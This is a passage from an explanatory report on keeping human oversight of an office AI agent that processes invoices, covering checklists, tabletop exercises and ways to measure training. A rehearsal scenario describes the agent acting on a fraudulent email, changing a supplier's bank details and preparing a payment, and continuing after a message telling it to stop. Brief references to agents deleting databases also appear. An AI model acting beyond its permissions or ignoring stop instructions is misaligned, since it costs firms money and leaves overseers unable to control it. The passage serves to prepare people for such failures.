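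*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw employees losing skills. The leaders reported impressions rather than measurements, but many firms evidently take the risk seriously.

A clerk who reviews the agent's work after years of processing invoices herself will probably not forget how to compare two prices. She is more likely to lose track of which supplier always sends two bills, or which one agreed to a discount by phone, because she learned such things while doing the work. A new colleague who has only reviewed the agent's output may never learn them, and would also struggle to take over if the agent broke down.

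Pilots regularly fly without the autopilot to keep their skills, and the World Economic Forum article recommends similar practice for office workers. Each month, the clerk could take ten invoices from her random sample and process them by hand before she sees what the agent did. At six minutes each, this would take an hour, and it would also give her ten judgements made without the agent's influence. A new colleague should probably do many more than ten, starting before they see the agent.

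## Using checklists before and after launch

Before launch, the clerk has to make sure that IT has removed the agent's permission to edit supplier records, that somebody has tested the off switch, and that the five test invoices have passed since the last change to the instruction. After launch, she has to draw a sample every month and process ten invoices by hand. She does all this between other jobs, and some of it depends on colleagues.

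A checklist helps people remember steps they already know. Suppose IT lets the agent edit supplier records for a day to load test data, and nobody removes the permission afterwards. Everyone involved knows it should be removed, and a line on a list would remind them. Going through the list also makes people pause when they would rather get on with the launch, and it gives a junior employee grounds to object. If the finance manager wants the agent running by the end of the month, the clerk may find it easier to say that line 2 is still blank than to say that she feels uneasy.

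A checklist can't replace judgement in a case its writer didn't foresee. If a large supplier merges with a rival and starts billing under a new name, the agent could hold back dozens of correct invoices. Every item on the checklist might be in order, but somebody would still have to notice the problem and decide what to do.

No study appears to have tested whether a checklist improves the deployment of AI agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) proposes a checklist of ten questions, each with advice on how to satisfy it, but doesn't report anyone using it. The best-tested similar checklist comes from surgery.

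### Two studies of a surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff introduce themselves by name and role, confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and count the sponges. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison across Ontario, where the health ministry had required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist.

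| | Eight hospitals | Ontario (101 hospitals) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the comparison | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 109,341 operations before, 106,370 after |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Introduction | A local leader, training, and feedback on each hospital's weak points | No compulsory team training or standard method |
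| Evidence of use | Staff took all six measured safety steps for 34% of patients before and 57% after | Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The plausible range for the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher, so the checklist may have helped a little there but almost certainly did not halve deaths.

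Later results are also mixed. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review, reports that the checklist was associated with a 37% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients in Scotland, with no similar improvement among other patients. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so it may account for only part of the fall. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a study of 45,591 patients in 28 European countries that found no clear relationship between checklist use and death rates within individual countries.

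### Why the results differ

Ontario's patients faced less risk to begin with. About 61% of the operations were day surgery and a fifth were on eyes, which left few deaths to prevent. Lower risk can't be the whole explanation, because the death rate among Ontario's emergency patients fell only from 4.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and people often work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not an observer was in the room, but staff knew about the study either way. At one hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though the share of patients who received all six measured steps stayed at 94%. The new team briefings, which the researchers could not measure, may have helped, or staff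 may have been taking more care.

Another explanation is that Ontario's hospitals used the checklist less faithfully than they reported. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Deaths there fell only among patients with a completed checklist. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, since staff may skip a checklist in an emergency, when the patient is more likely to die anyway.

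Training could matter too. Urbach and colleagues note that the other studies with large effects combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checks. However, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had provided some special programme or education when they introduced their checklists, so a brief introduction may not be enough.

### What carries over to office work

The gap between reporting a check and doing it is the finding that applies most directly to AI agents. An employer that counts completed forms, as Ontario's ministry did, gives people a reason to complete them whether or not they do the checks. The case for talking through the list together is also fairly strong. The clerk, the finance manager and the IT administrator could do this in twenty minutes, and the administrator might mention a tool the other two had never heard of.

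Some of the benefit of checklists in surgery came from changes they prompted in hospital routines. Three of the eight hospitals in the 2009 study switched to giving antibiotics in the operating room, and across all eight the share of patients who got them properly rose from 56% to 83%. In an office, a checklist item about an AI agent's permissions can lead IT to remove one. The software then blocks that action even if nobody looks at the checklist again.

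Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A surgical team uses its checklist every day, whereas a mid-sized firm may launch only one agent a year, so the clerk's monthly checks are more like the surgical routine than her launch is. The surgical items also had evidence behind them. Earlier studies had shown that well-timed antibiotics cut infections by 33% to 88%, and no item on an agent checklist has similar evidence. The clerk could follow her list perfectly and still gain little if it contains the wrong steps.

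### How people fill in AI checklists

Technology companies have used checklists, toolkits and guidelines for years to make their AI fairer and safer. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of this work. Companies had adopted more of these aids, but employees often lacked training and support, and the aids often did not suit their daily tasks. Only two of the studies reported controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. The research is therefore better evidence of what people in the industry think of these aids than of whether the aids prevent harm.

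Researchers who submit papers to EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, must answer a 23-question checklist on matters such as risks, data and consent. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed the checklists for 3,214 papers accepted in 2025. In the main part of the conference, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were empty or very brief. About 6% of all checklists contained a contradiction between a main question and one of its sub-questions. The first figure may overstate carelessness, because a short explanation can be a good one, but the contradictions are stronger evidence of it.

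Jinnath and Zhao also describe an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions, which found that some authors had given the same answer to every question. Papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. This may be because better papers have more to say "yes" to, but an author who noticed the pattern would be tempted to tick "yes" even when it wasn't true. These authors were researchers describing their own papers, but a manager who has promised an agent by the end of the month faces a similar temptation.

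### Two agent checklists from public bodies

Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) gives government agencies in New South Wales 40 tick-boxes: ten for deciding whether a task needs an agent, 17 to complete before a pilot and 13 before regular use. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, the PCPD (2026), lists 31 items for organisations and individuals, from choosing an agent to uninstalling it. Neither list is compulsory, but the law firm Linklaters says the Hong Kong guidance indicates what the regulator regards as compliant.

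The New South Wales list is stronger on people and failures. Agencies should name an owner for each agent, train that person and the support staff, record error rates before the pilot, and test under realistic conditions whether people can take over the work. Each owner should have no more than three to five agents without an exemption. The Hong Kong list is stronger on access and use after launch. It has ten items on the period of use, including backing up data and promptly withdrawing sensitive permissions, but no item on testing whether someone can stop the agent.

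The clerk would struggle with parts of both, such as "decision lineage" in one and "Internet-facing surfaces" in the other. She should also be wary of the New South Wales boxes for choosing work, because none covers whether anyone can check the agent's work or undo it. Agencies are meant to treat each ticked box as strengthening the case for an agent, and disputed bills fit the boxes for complex paths, free-text input and a lot of effort.

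Some checklist items are too easy to tick because hardly anyone will admit that they haven't met them. One example, from Hong Kong, is that users should "acquire a comprehensive understanding of the relevant knowledge about agentic AI".

### A checklist for the invoice agent

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) gives "there is a stop button" as one example of an item that a future checklist for the EU's AI Act might contain. The clerk could truthfully tick that item even if she lacked permission to press the button. The paper contrasts such checklists with tests of whether oversight works, but a good checklist item can include a small test of this kind. When someone in a National AI Centre discussion exercise says they would check the policy, the Centre advises the person leading it to ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded.

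The list below applies the same idea to the clerk's agent. She can't complete any line with a yes or a no.

| Line | Question | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| | **Before launch** | |
| 1 | Who is responsible for the agent's work? | The owner, the stand-in, and the date the stand-in last ran the queue alone |
| 2 | Who can stop the agent? | That person's name and telephone number, the date of the last test, and how many minutes the stop took |
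| 3 | What can the agent's account do? | The date IT printed its permissions, and every difference from the clerk's table |
| 4 | Does the software block a forbidden action? | The date someone told the agent to change bank details in a test copy, and the error message that appeared |
| 5 | Does the instruction work? | The date of the current version, and the results of the five test invoices, each run three times |
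| 6 | How did the agent handle last year's invoices? | The number tried, the number wrong, and what went wrong |
| 7 | How often did payments go wrong without the agent? | Duplicates and wrong amounts in the three months before launch |
| | **Every month** | |
| 8 | What did the random sample show? | The number checked, the number wrong, and where the results are |
| 9 | What happened at the approval gates? | The number of requests, the number refused, and the reason for the latest refusal |
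| 10 | Can the office manage without the agent? | Who last processed ten invoices by hand, and when |

The agent does not launch until the first seven lines are filled in, and the clerk should be able to insist on this without the manager's permission. She repeats lines 3 to 6 whenever someone changes the model, the tools or the instruction. Line 2 needs retesting every few months, because the person who can stop the agent may change jobs. Nobody has tested this list either, so she should expect to revise it after the first few months.

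### Signs of box-ticking

A manager can usually tell from old checklists whether people still take them seriously. The owner's name should stay the same from month to month, but the reason for the latest refusal should probably change. If line 8 reads "150 checked, none wrong" five months in a row, the manager should ask to see the invoices. Filling in the form includes printing the permissions for line 3 and running a test for line 4, so anyone who finishes in 40 seconds has probably copied the last one.

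Lines can also contradict each other. If the sample in line 8 includes two wrong payments above the approval limit, but line 9 records no refusals, the approver missed both.

In a larger firm, a checklist that has never delayed a launch is suspicious. Suppose one launch in five has a real gap when the team meets to go through the list. The chance of finding no gaps in ten launches in a row is then about 11% (0.8^10), and in twenty it is about 1%. An innocent explanation may be that teams fix the gaps before the meeting, in which case they should be able to produce an earlier draft with blanks in it.

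Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for explanations, but people can easily pad an empty answer. The manager could instead pick two lines at random each month and ask for the evidence, which would take only about ten minutes. An employee can still invent a date, but by analogy with the die-rolling experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people may find it harder to write a false date than to tick a box falsely.

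## Rehearsing failures with tabletop exercises

The clerk's checklist names the person who can stop the agent, but a supplier might call to complain while that person is on a plane and the clerk is on holiday. A tabletop exercise is an inexpensive way to find out what the clerk's colleagues would do. A small team talks through an invented incident step by step.

A facilitator reads out the opening scenario, and the others respond as they would in their own jobs or in roles the facilitator gives them. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) explains that prepared messages, or "injects", keep the discussion moving. An inject might be an email, a news story or an extract from a log, and it may spoil the plan the team has just agreed on. Only the facilitator knows the injects in advance. At the end, the team reviews its decisions and writes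 down what it will change, who will do it and by when.

Participants in a tabletop exercise only talk, whereas in a drill or live exercise the IT administrator would switch off an agent while somebody timed it.

### The Australian exercises

In January 2026, Australia's National AI Centre published one-hour exercises for people like the clerk's colleagues. Participants need no technical knowledge, and the facilitator doesn't have to be senior or an expert.

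The exercises cover three scenarios. The Centre recommends groups of three to five, including the facilitator. Everyone reads the Centre's six essential AI practices beforehand, which the exercises help a team apply, but first sees the scenario on the day. The facilitator spends ten minutes introducing it, then allows ten for a first discussion, thirty for the injects (new developments in the scenario), and ten for agreeing actions.

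| Scenario | What goes wrong | What the group considers | Is the AI an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam, the helpful assistant | A chatbot saves work but starts giving customers misleading information | Who is accountable, how the business would notice harm to customers, what controls apply to a supplier's tool | No, it answers customers |
| The invisible shortlist | A tool for screening job applicants raises concerns about discrimination | Where human judgement comes in, how to involve staff and applicants | Apparently not, since the guide refers to decisions "supported by AI" |
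| The winning application | A grant application drafted with AI contains inaccurate citations and claims | How staff check facts under time pressure, whether to disclose the use of AI | No, it drafts text |

A firm that ran the first scenario would practise dealing with misled customers. It would not practise stopping software that was still preparing payments.

The guide describes some ways a group can avoid the difficult questions. In the chatbot scenario, people may want to fix the tool or blame the company that sold it. In the grant scenario, they may play down the errors because the application succeeded. The facilitator then brings the group back to who was accountable and how anyone would have caught the mistake, without blaming individuals.

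Each exercise comes with a reporting template for insights and next steps. The Centre suggests recording up to three priority problems and one to three actions on which the organisation could realistically make progress within the next few months. The facilitator assigns the actions and sends round a short summary afterwards.

Two of the Centre's rules suit chatbots better than agents. The Centre tells facilitators to steer the discussion away from how the AI works, which is sensible when the group would otherwise spend its time guessing about algorithms. With an agent, however, the group needs to know whether the off switch works and who has permission to use it. The Centre also tells facilitators to leave the core of each scenario unchanged, so a firm with an agent would do better to write its own scenarios. The guide gives no results from organisations that have run the exercises.

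### Exercises for specialists

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a very different exercise in June 2024. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia working through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. The participants included OpenAI, NVIDIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency. Much of the exercise was about how companies and government agencies should share information during an incident.

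According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025 and credits about 150 specialists who took part in the two exercises. The playbook explains how organisations can voluntarily report AI incidents and what CISA may do with the information. CISA has not shown that the playbook has helped anyone respond to incidents faster.

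josephtlucas, in *Thoughts*, a blog post about the CISA exercise, points out that the members of such a group may be one another's customers, competitors and suppliers, so they don't all have the same reasons to share what they know. The clerk could have this problem too, if the company that sold the agent is reluctant to admit a fault.

RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions on a fictional AI model that criminals used for cyberattacks. One of the main topics was when such attacks become a national crisis rather than a routine problem. On a smaller scale, an accounts office needs to decide whether one strange payment is enough reason to stop the agent.

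### An hour with the invoice agent

The clerk's firm could write an exercise about its own agent, using the Australian timetable. (Others could be based on real incidents, such as the deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS.) In the scenario, the clerk is on leave, so she can act as facilitator, handing out the facts but refusing to answer questions about the agent. The other participants are the finance manager, the IT administrator, the purchasing manager and the colleague who stands in for the clerk.

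The invented cause is that IT never removed the agent's one-day permission to edit supplier records, a mistake that line 3 of her checklist should have caught. The group doesn't know this at the start.

| Time | New fact | Question | Weak answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 minutes | The chair supplier telephones. A payment of £10,200 was due on Friday and hasn't arrived, but the accounting software shows it as paid. | Who does what in the next ten minutes? | "We'd look into it and get back to them." | "The stand-in compares the account we paid with the one we used last time. The finance manager calls the supplier on the number in our records, in case the caller was a fraudster." |
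| Next 10 | The log shows that the agent received an email with new bank details, changed the supplier's record and prepared the payment. | What can we still save? | "The agent isn't allowed to do that." | "The finance manager asks our bank to try to recover the money, and releases no other payments. IT lists every supplier record the agent has changed." |
| Next 10 | The clerk who set up the agent is on leave and nobody can reach her until Thursday. | Who is responsible for the agent today? | "IT, presumably." | "The stand-in. Her name is on the checklist, she can open the log, and she ran the queue alone last month." |
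| Next 10 | The agent is still working through the mailbox. Nobody in the room knows how to stop it. | How do we stop it in the next five minutes? | "We'd send it a message telling it to stop." | "We don't know the proper way, so the IT administrator disables its user account and its access to the mailbox, then checks the log for new activity." |
| Last 10 | None | What will be different next month? | "Everyone should be more alert to fraud." | "We'll make three changes, each with an owner and a date." |

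In most meetings, nobody would question the weak answers. "The agent isn't allowed to do that" confuses an instruction with a permission, the same mistake that led to the missing money. Messaging the agent to stop is also only an instruction, as Summer Yue found.

The questions call for a decision by a certain time because general questions tend to get general answers. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 15 studies, recommends specific questions, such as whether to close schools at this point in an outbreak. It also advises choosing one main aim. The aim here is to find out whether the office can stop the agent without the clerk, so the facilitator should cut short any debate about whether the firm should have bought the agent.

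The group might agree on these actions:

| Action | Owner | Due | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print the agent's real permissions and remove any right to edit supplier records | IT administrator | Tomorrow | The error message when someone attempts a change in the test copy |
| Write the steps for stopping the agent on a card, and have the stand-in try them | Finance manager | Friday | The number of minutes the stop took |
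| Show on the approval screen when a supplier's bank details last changed | IT administrator, with the software company | End of the month | A picture of the new screen |

The third action comes from asking how this payment got through, a question the group ought to raise itself. The first payment to a new bank account needs approval, and the manager releases every payment, so two people must have let it through. A junior colleague may not want to point this out if the manager is at the table.

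*Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) draws lessons from 31 exercises with American health departments. According to Chambers and colleagues, the paper found that some people are less comfortable making mistakes in front of certain colleagues, and it suggests small groups of people with similar levels of responsibility. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* also cites research that identified organisational hierarchy as an obstacle. An office of five can't form separate groups, but the facilitator can ask the manager to answer last.

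### Confidence and knowledge

No study appears to have tested whether an exercise like this one helps people handle an AI agent. Most of the evidence on tabletop exercises comes from health emergencies, with some from computer security.

*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies of exercises that prepared ambulance crews, doctors and others for disasters. It uses Kirkpatrick's scheme to sort what each study measured, and adds a category for performance during the exercise.

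| What the study measured | Number of the 13 studies |
|---|---|
| Participants' reactions | 10 |
| Learning | 10 |
| Performance during the exercise | 8 |
| Behaviour at work afterwards | 2 |
| Results for the organisation or its patients | 3 |

Only one of the 13 was a randomised trial. Chumvanichaya, Yuksen and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of SIEVE, SORT, and START triage training effectiveness*, taught 83 paramedic students in Thailand three methods of deciding which casualties to treat first. All of them heard a lecture, then 41 did a 40-minute tabletop exercise in groups of four and 42 practised alone in virtual reality.

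Both groups knew more afterwards. A week later, the students assessed ten people trained to act as casualties, and the virtual reality group was more accurate with one of the three methods, averaging 14.4 against 12.1. The trial had no lecture-only group, so it can't show how much the tabletop exercise added.

The research in computer security is thinner. Vykopal and colleagues found 140 papers that might be relevant and reviewed the 14 that met their criteria. Three dealt with assessing participants or facilitators. Six evaluated the exercise itself, but none reported using a specific research method. They relied on discussions, comments and surveys, so they can't establish how much anyone learned.

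Greater confidence alone may not help. If the finance manager leaves feeling better prepared but nobody has found out how to stop the agent, the firm may be slower to ask for help when something goes wrong.

### Gaps found in plans

The best argument for tabletop exercises is that they can reveal problems in an office even if nobody's skills improve, and a session takes five hours of staff time plus some preparation. If five people can't name anyone able to switch off the agent, they don't need a randomised trial to know that this matters. The argument fits the clerk's situation well, because a mid-sized firm could easily launch an agent without deciding who would stop it.

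Chambers and colleagues cite several studies in which exercises helped organisations find weaknesses in their emergency plans. The research on how to run exercises well is weaker. Only six of the 15 studies they reviewed gave enough information to meet more than half the items on a standard quality checklist, and much of the advice comes from people reflecting on exercises they designed themselves.

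Someone still has to fix the gaps an exercise reveals. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) point out in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* that health services repeatedly identify the same lessons, in exercises and in real emergencies, which suggests that they often fail to act on them.

### Performance in a real emergency

Skryabina and colleagues had a rare chance to study an exercise that was soon followed by a real emergency. On 22 March 2017, 108 health workers in Manchester, mostly commanders, attended Exercise Elsa, a one-day tabletop exercise on a new plan for sending large numbers of casualties to different hospitals. A week later, ambulance and hospital staff practised the plan in real time in a live exercise, Exercise Socrates. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena.

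The researchers later surveyed 86 people who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, nearly all of them in Manchester. The 36 who had attended a recent exercise felt better prepared by their training than the other 50 did, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But they did not rate their own performance or their organisation's coordination significantly higher. Almost everyone in both groups said their role had been clear (92% and 90%).

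Of the 28 respondents who had attended the live exercise, 24 said it had made a difference to their response. Only five of the 13 who had attended the tabletop exercise said the same about it, and three of those five had attended both. This isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, because the numbers are small and commanders may benefit in ways they don't notice, but it does suggest caution about expecting much from discussion alone.

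The interviews give a better idea of how exercises might help. Staff had corrected some simple problems with blood supplies before the attack. One person had learned to keep space in the operating theatres for head injuries, and said, "I behaved differently that night". Another thought the hospitals used the new plan only because Socrates had given them confidence in it.

Skryabina and colleagues' detailed evidence consists of what people remembered months later, though they call it strong and objective. People who valued the exercises may have been more willing to respond, and nobody can know how the same staff would have performed without the exercises.

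This is also the only study of a real mass-casualty emergency among the 13 that Prashanth and colleagues reviewed. They count it as research on tabletop exercises, but the scenario they list for it, a suicide bombing and an armed attack, is from Socrates. So the strongest evidence linking a "tabletop" exercise to a real disaster comes mostly from people who had practised doing their jobs. The other two studies with organisation-level results reported changes in hospitals' preparedness.

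*Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, announced an analysis of how firms' precautions relate to cyber incidents. Computer Weekly reports that organisations that regularly held tabletop exercises and drills were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. The exercises may not be the cause, because such organisations probably also have larger security teams and install updates sooner. The figure also combines tabletop exercises with drills, and Marsh has long encouraged its clients to plan for incidents.

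### Untidy scenarios and unfinished actions

Real failures are messier than the ones in exercises. A 2014 paper covered in Vykopal and colleagues' review argues that tabletop exercises don't reflect uncertain problems with no obvious solution, and suggests that participants bring their own unsolved problems. The invoice exercise has this fault because the facts arrive in a convenient order and the log shows exactly what the agent did. In a real office, the relevant log line might be one of 2,000, and the first person to read it might misunderstand it.

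The clerk can make her scenario less straightforward by adding a false lead, such as a second supplier whose missing payment is simply late. She could also leave some of it to chance. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes HAIWIRE, a free exercise about AI failures in which players draw a random incident and then random injects. A game can take as little as twenty minutes.

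An AI model can also help run an exercise. *AgentBnB* (2025) reports a small pilot in which graduate students practised responding to cyberattacks with support from a language model. The format worked without the usual organising, which might appeal to a firm without a facilitator, but the pilot did not show that the students would handle a real attack better.

In discussion, people also miss mistakes that appear as soon as they try to act. Skryabina and colleagues cite cases where live exercises revealed problems that discussions had not. Vykopal and colleagues propose letting participants carry out simulated actions instead of only describing them. When the IT administrator says he would disable the agent's account, the clerk can ask him to do it in the test copy while the others wait. He may find that he needs a password that only the software company has.

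Some actions may still go unfinished. Chambers and colleagues describe two kinds of debrief, one straight after the exercise and one a few weeks later. The clerk could use the second to ask for proof that each action was finished. Six months later she could repeat the exercise with somebody else absent, and if the group still can't stop the agent, the first exercise achieved little.

Memory will have faded by then too. One Manchester responder panicked for the first couple of minutes, then found an "action card" and followed its instructions. The responder wasn't sure the response would have gone as well six months after the exercise. The card for stopping the agent should therefore be somewhere the stand-in can reach without the clerk's password.

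## Measuring whether the training worked

If the clerk takes a course and wrong payments fall the following year, the firm can't tell whether the course caused the drop unless it knows what would have happened otherwise. Nobody has yet answered that question for training on AI agents. The best workplace evidence on similar training is about phishing emails, which criminals send to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password.

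### The phishing experiment

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. In each of eight months in 2023, the centre sent a fake phishing email to more than 19,500 employees, including nurses, doctors, and finance and HR staff. It used ten different emails in all.

The centre randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, anyone who clicked the link saw an error page. In the other four, a click opened a short lesson. Some lessons were static pages and others included questions. They covered either general advice or the email the person had just fallen for.

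Employees in the lesson groups clicked on later emails 1.7 percentage points less often on average. With so many people, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small compared with the differences between emails. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

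All employees also had to take an online security course every year. Earlier research suggests that such knowledge fades within months, so if the course worked, people who had just finished it should have clicked less than those who took it long ago. Ho and colleagues found no significant relation between clicking and time since the course. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of lessons, because the centre did not randomly withhold the annual course from anyone. Comparing people by time since the course also cannot detect a benefit that never fades.

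More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of later clicking a phishing link than those who opened one and left. But employees chose whether to finish, and those who did may already have been more careful with email.

Ho and colleagues point out that people who finished a static lesson did no better than those who didn't, so a careful personality can't easily explain the whole difference. However, finishing a static lesson took only a click at the bottom of a page, so different kinds of people may have finished the two kinds of lesson. The centre could have settled this by randomly choosing who had to finish.

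*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) shows how such comparisons can mislead. At another university, employees who had clicked on one fake email, and so had seen a lesson, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Most of the repeat clicking came from lasting differences between employees, so the gap does not mean that the lesson doubled the risk. Clicking and seeing the lesson still seemed to raise the chance of another click, by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

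### Replies from defenders of training

Roger Grimes works for KnowBe4, the company that supplied the medical centre's annual course. In SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, he argues that studies critical of the training never run it as his company recommends, with simulated phishing at least once a month. He says the share of people who click falls from over 30% to under 5% among KnowBe4's customers.

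Grimes admits his bias, and his figures have no untrained comparison group. A company could get a similar fall in clicks without training by sending the holiday email in January and the password email in December. The medical centre's schedule was also close to monthly. His better argument is that some phishing gets past every technical defence, so employees will still have to deal with it. Across 19,500 people, a reduction of 1.7 percentage points prevents about 330 clicks per round of emails, though many clicks remain and an attacker may need only one.

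Other defenders of the training think employers should make people finish the lessons. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies, where anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before returning to work. Successful phishing halved within six months. Since the rule applied to everyone, there was again no untrained group for comparison, and the emails' success rates ranged from zero to 36%.

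Controlled experiments are less encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports that among employees offered a voluntary lesson, 801 clicked on two or more fake emails, compared with 647 in an equally large group that wasn't offered one. Ho and colleagues cite a later experiment in which people given lessons did no better than those sent only a warning email. They also cite evidence that compulsory lessons work no better than voluntary ones.

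The content of a lesson may matter more than making it compulsory. Hydari and colleagues found that repeat clicking largely disappeared when the lesson urged people to report suspicious messages. The comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that the clerk's lesson should cover what to do about altered bank details as well as how to spot them.

### How overseeing an agent differs

Training employees to oversee agents might work better than training them to spot phishing. Checking the agent is part of the clerk's job, so she has more reason to finish a lesson than a nurse who opens email to get on with something else. The clerk can also have IT permanently remove a dangerous permission, whereas an employee must recognise every new phishing email.

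Her task is harder in other ways. A phishing email often contains warning signs, such as an odd address, but a wrong invoice can look correct until she compares it with the delivery note. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing the output alone, and that nobody can list every failure in advance. A trainer therefore can't show her an example of each one.

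Because of these differences, the 1.7 points are a poor forecast for agent training. The medical centre's method is more useful to the clerk's firm than its result, because the centre used an untrained group, a random draw, and a record of what people did at their desks.

### Completions, satisfaction and confidence

After a course, an employer usually knows how many people finished it. In an average month, 83.7% of the medical centre's employees were up to date with their annual training, but being up to date made no visible difference to clicking.

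Satisfaction is no better as a measure of whether training worked. Grimes describes a conference talk at which about 90% of the audience raised their hands to say that security training works. They may have seen their colleagues improve after training, but they could not have seen how the same colleagues would have done without it. Alliger and colleagues pooled research on training and found that liking a course had almost no relation to later performance.

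Confidence can mislead, though it is the most tempting of these measures because it is easily mistaken for competence. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated how sure they were that their finished program met every requirement. They missed a hidden defect 43 times, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence four or five out of five. Their average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had found the defect. The time they spent was more informative, at 10.8 minutes when they found the defect and 5.8 when they missed it.

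Testing employees before and after the course can also be misleading. The same participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second. They had taken no course in between, though they had seen the results of their earlier work. An employer who had run a lesson during the break might have attributed the whole improvement to it.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. The samples are small, but the difference is a reason to test the clerk several weeks after a course rather than the same afternoon.

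### Measures of what people do

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues suggest measures such as whether people detect wrong outputs and how long they take to resolve a problem. An employer could use the four measures in this table for the invoice agent.

| Measure | How to collect it | What could distort it |
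|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | Someone outside the team plants known errors in finished invoices and counts how many the team reports | The team may query far more correct invoices too |
| Excess permissions | An auditor compares what the agent's account can do with what its task requires | IT may have removed permissions without being asked |
| Time to stop the agent | On an unannounced day, a manager asks the team to stop it and times how long it keeps acting | The result may depend on who is in the office |
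| Wrong actions reversed | An auditor checks a random sample of the agent's actions and counts how many wrong ones the team had already put right | The agent's mistakes may have become easier to spot |

Whoever plants the test errors must keep a list of them and remove any that remain before the manager releases payments. The firm should tell employees that it will plant errors, without saying when, and that the results won't affect their jobs. It should also vary the errors, because employees who catch duplicates may still miss altered bank details.

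Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend counting false alarms as well, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. They combine the two figures in a standard index of how well someone tells wrong work from right:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct items queried)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose that before a course, a team catches 44% of seeded errors and queries 5% of correct invoices. Its d′ is −0.15 + 1.64, or 1.49. After the course, it catches 54% of seeded errors but queries 10% of correct invoices, so its d′ is 0.10 + 1.28, or 1.38. The course has made the team more suspicious without making it better at telling good invoices from bad. The firm might still accept the extra queries if a missed error costs much more than a query.

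Gan and Gan also advise testing people with their usual automated checks off. In their simulated example, an organisation with an excellent automatic checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because staff have stopped practising. These figures come from a model, not from measurements. Still, if the clerk's software highlights doubtful invoices, a test with the highlighting on would partly measure the software as well as the clerk.

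### A trial with invoice teams

The clerk's firm has only one invoice agent, so suppose it belongs to a large group of companies, each with an accounts team and an agent of its own. The group wants to know whether a course helps teams catch more errors. It could proceed as follows:

1. Plant the same kinds of errors in every team's work and record how many each team catches.
2. Draw lots to decide which half of the teams takes the course in March and which half in September.
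3. Keep the agent, its permissions and the review screens the same for both halves.
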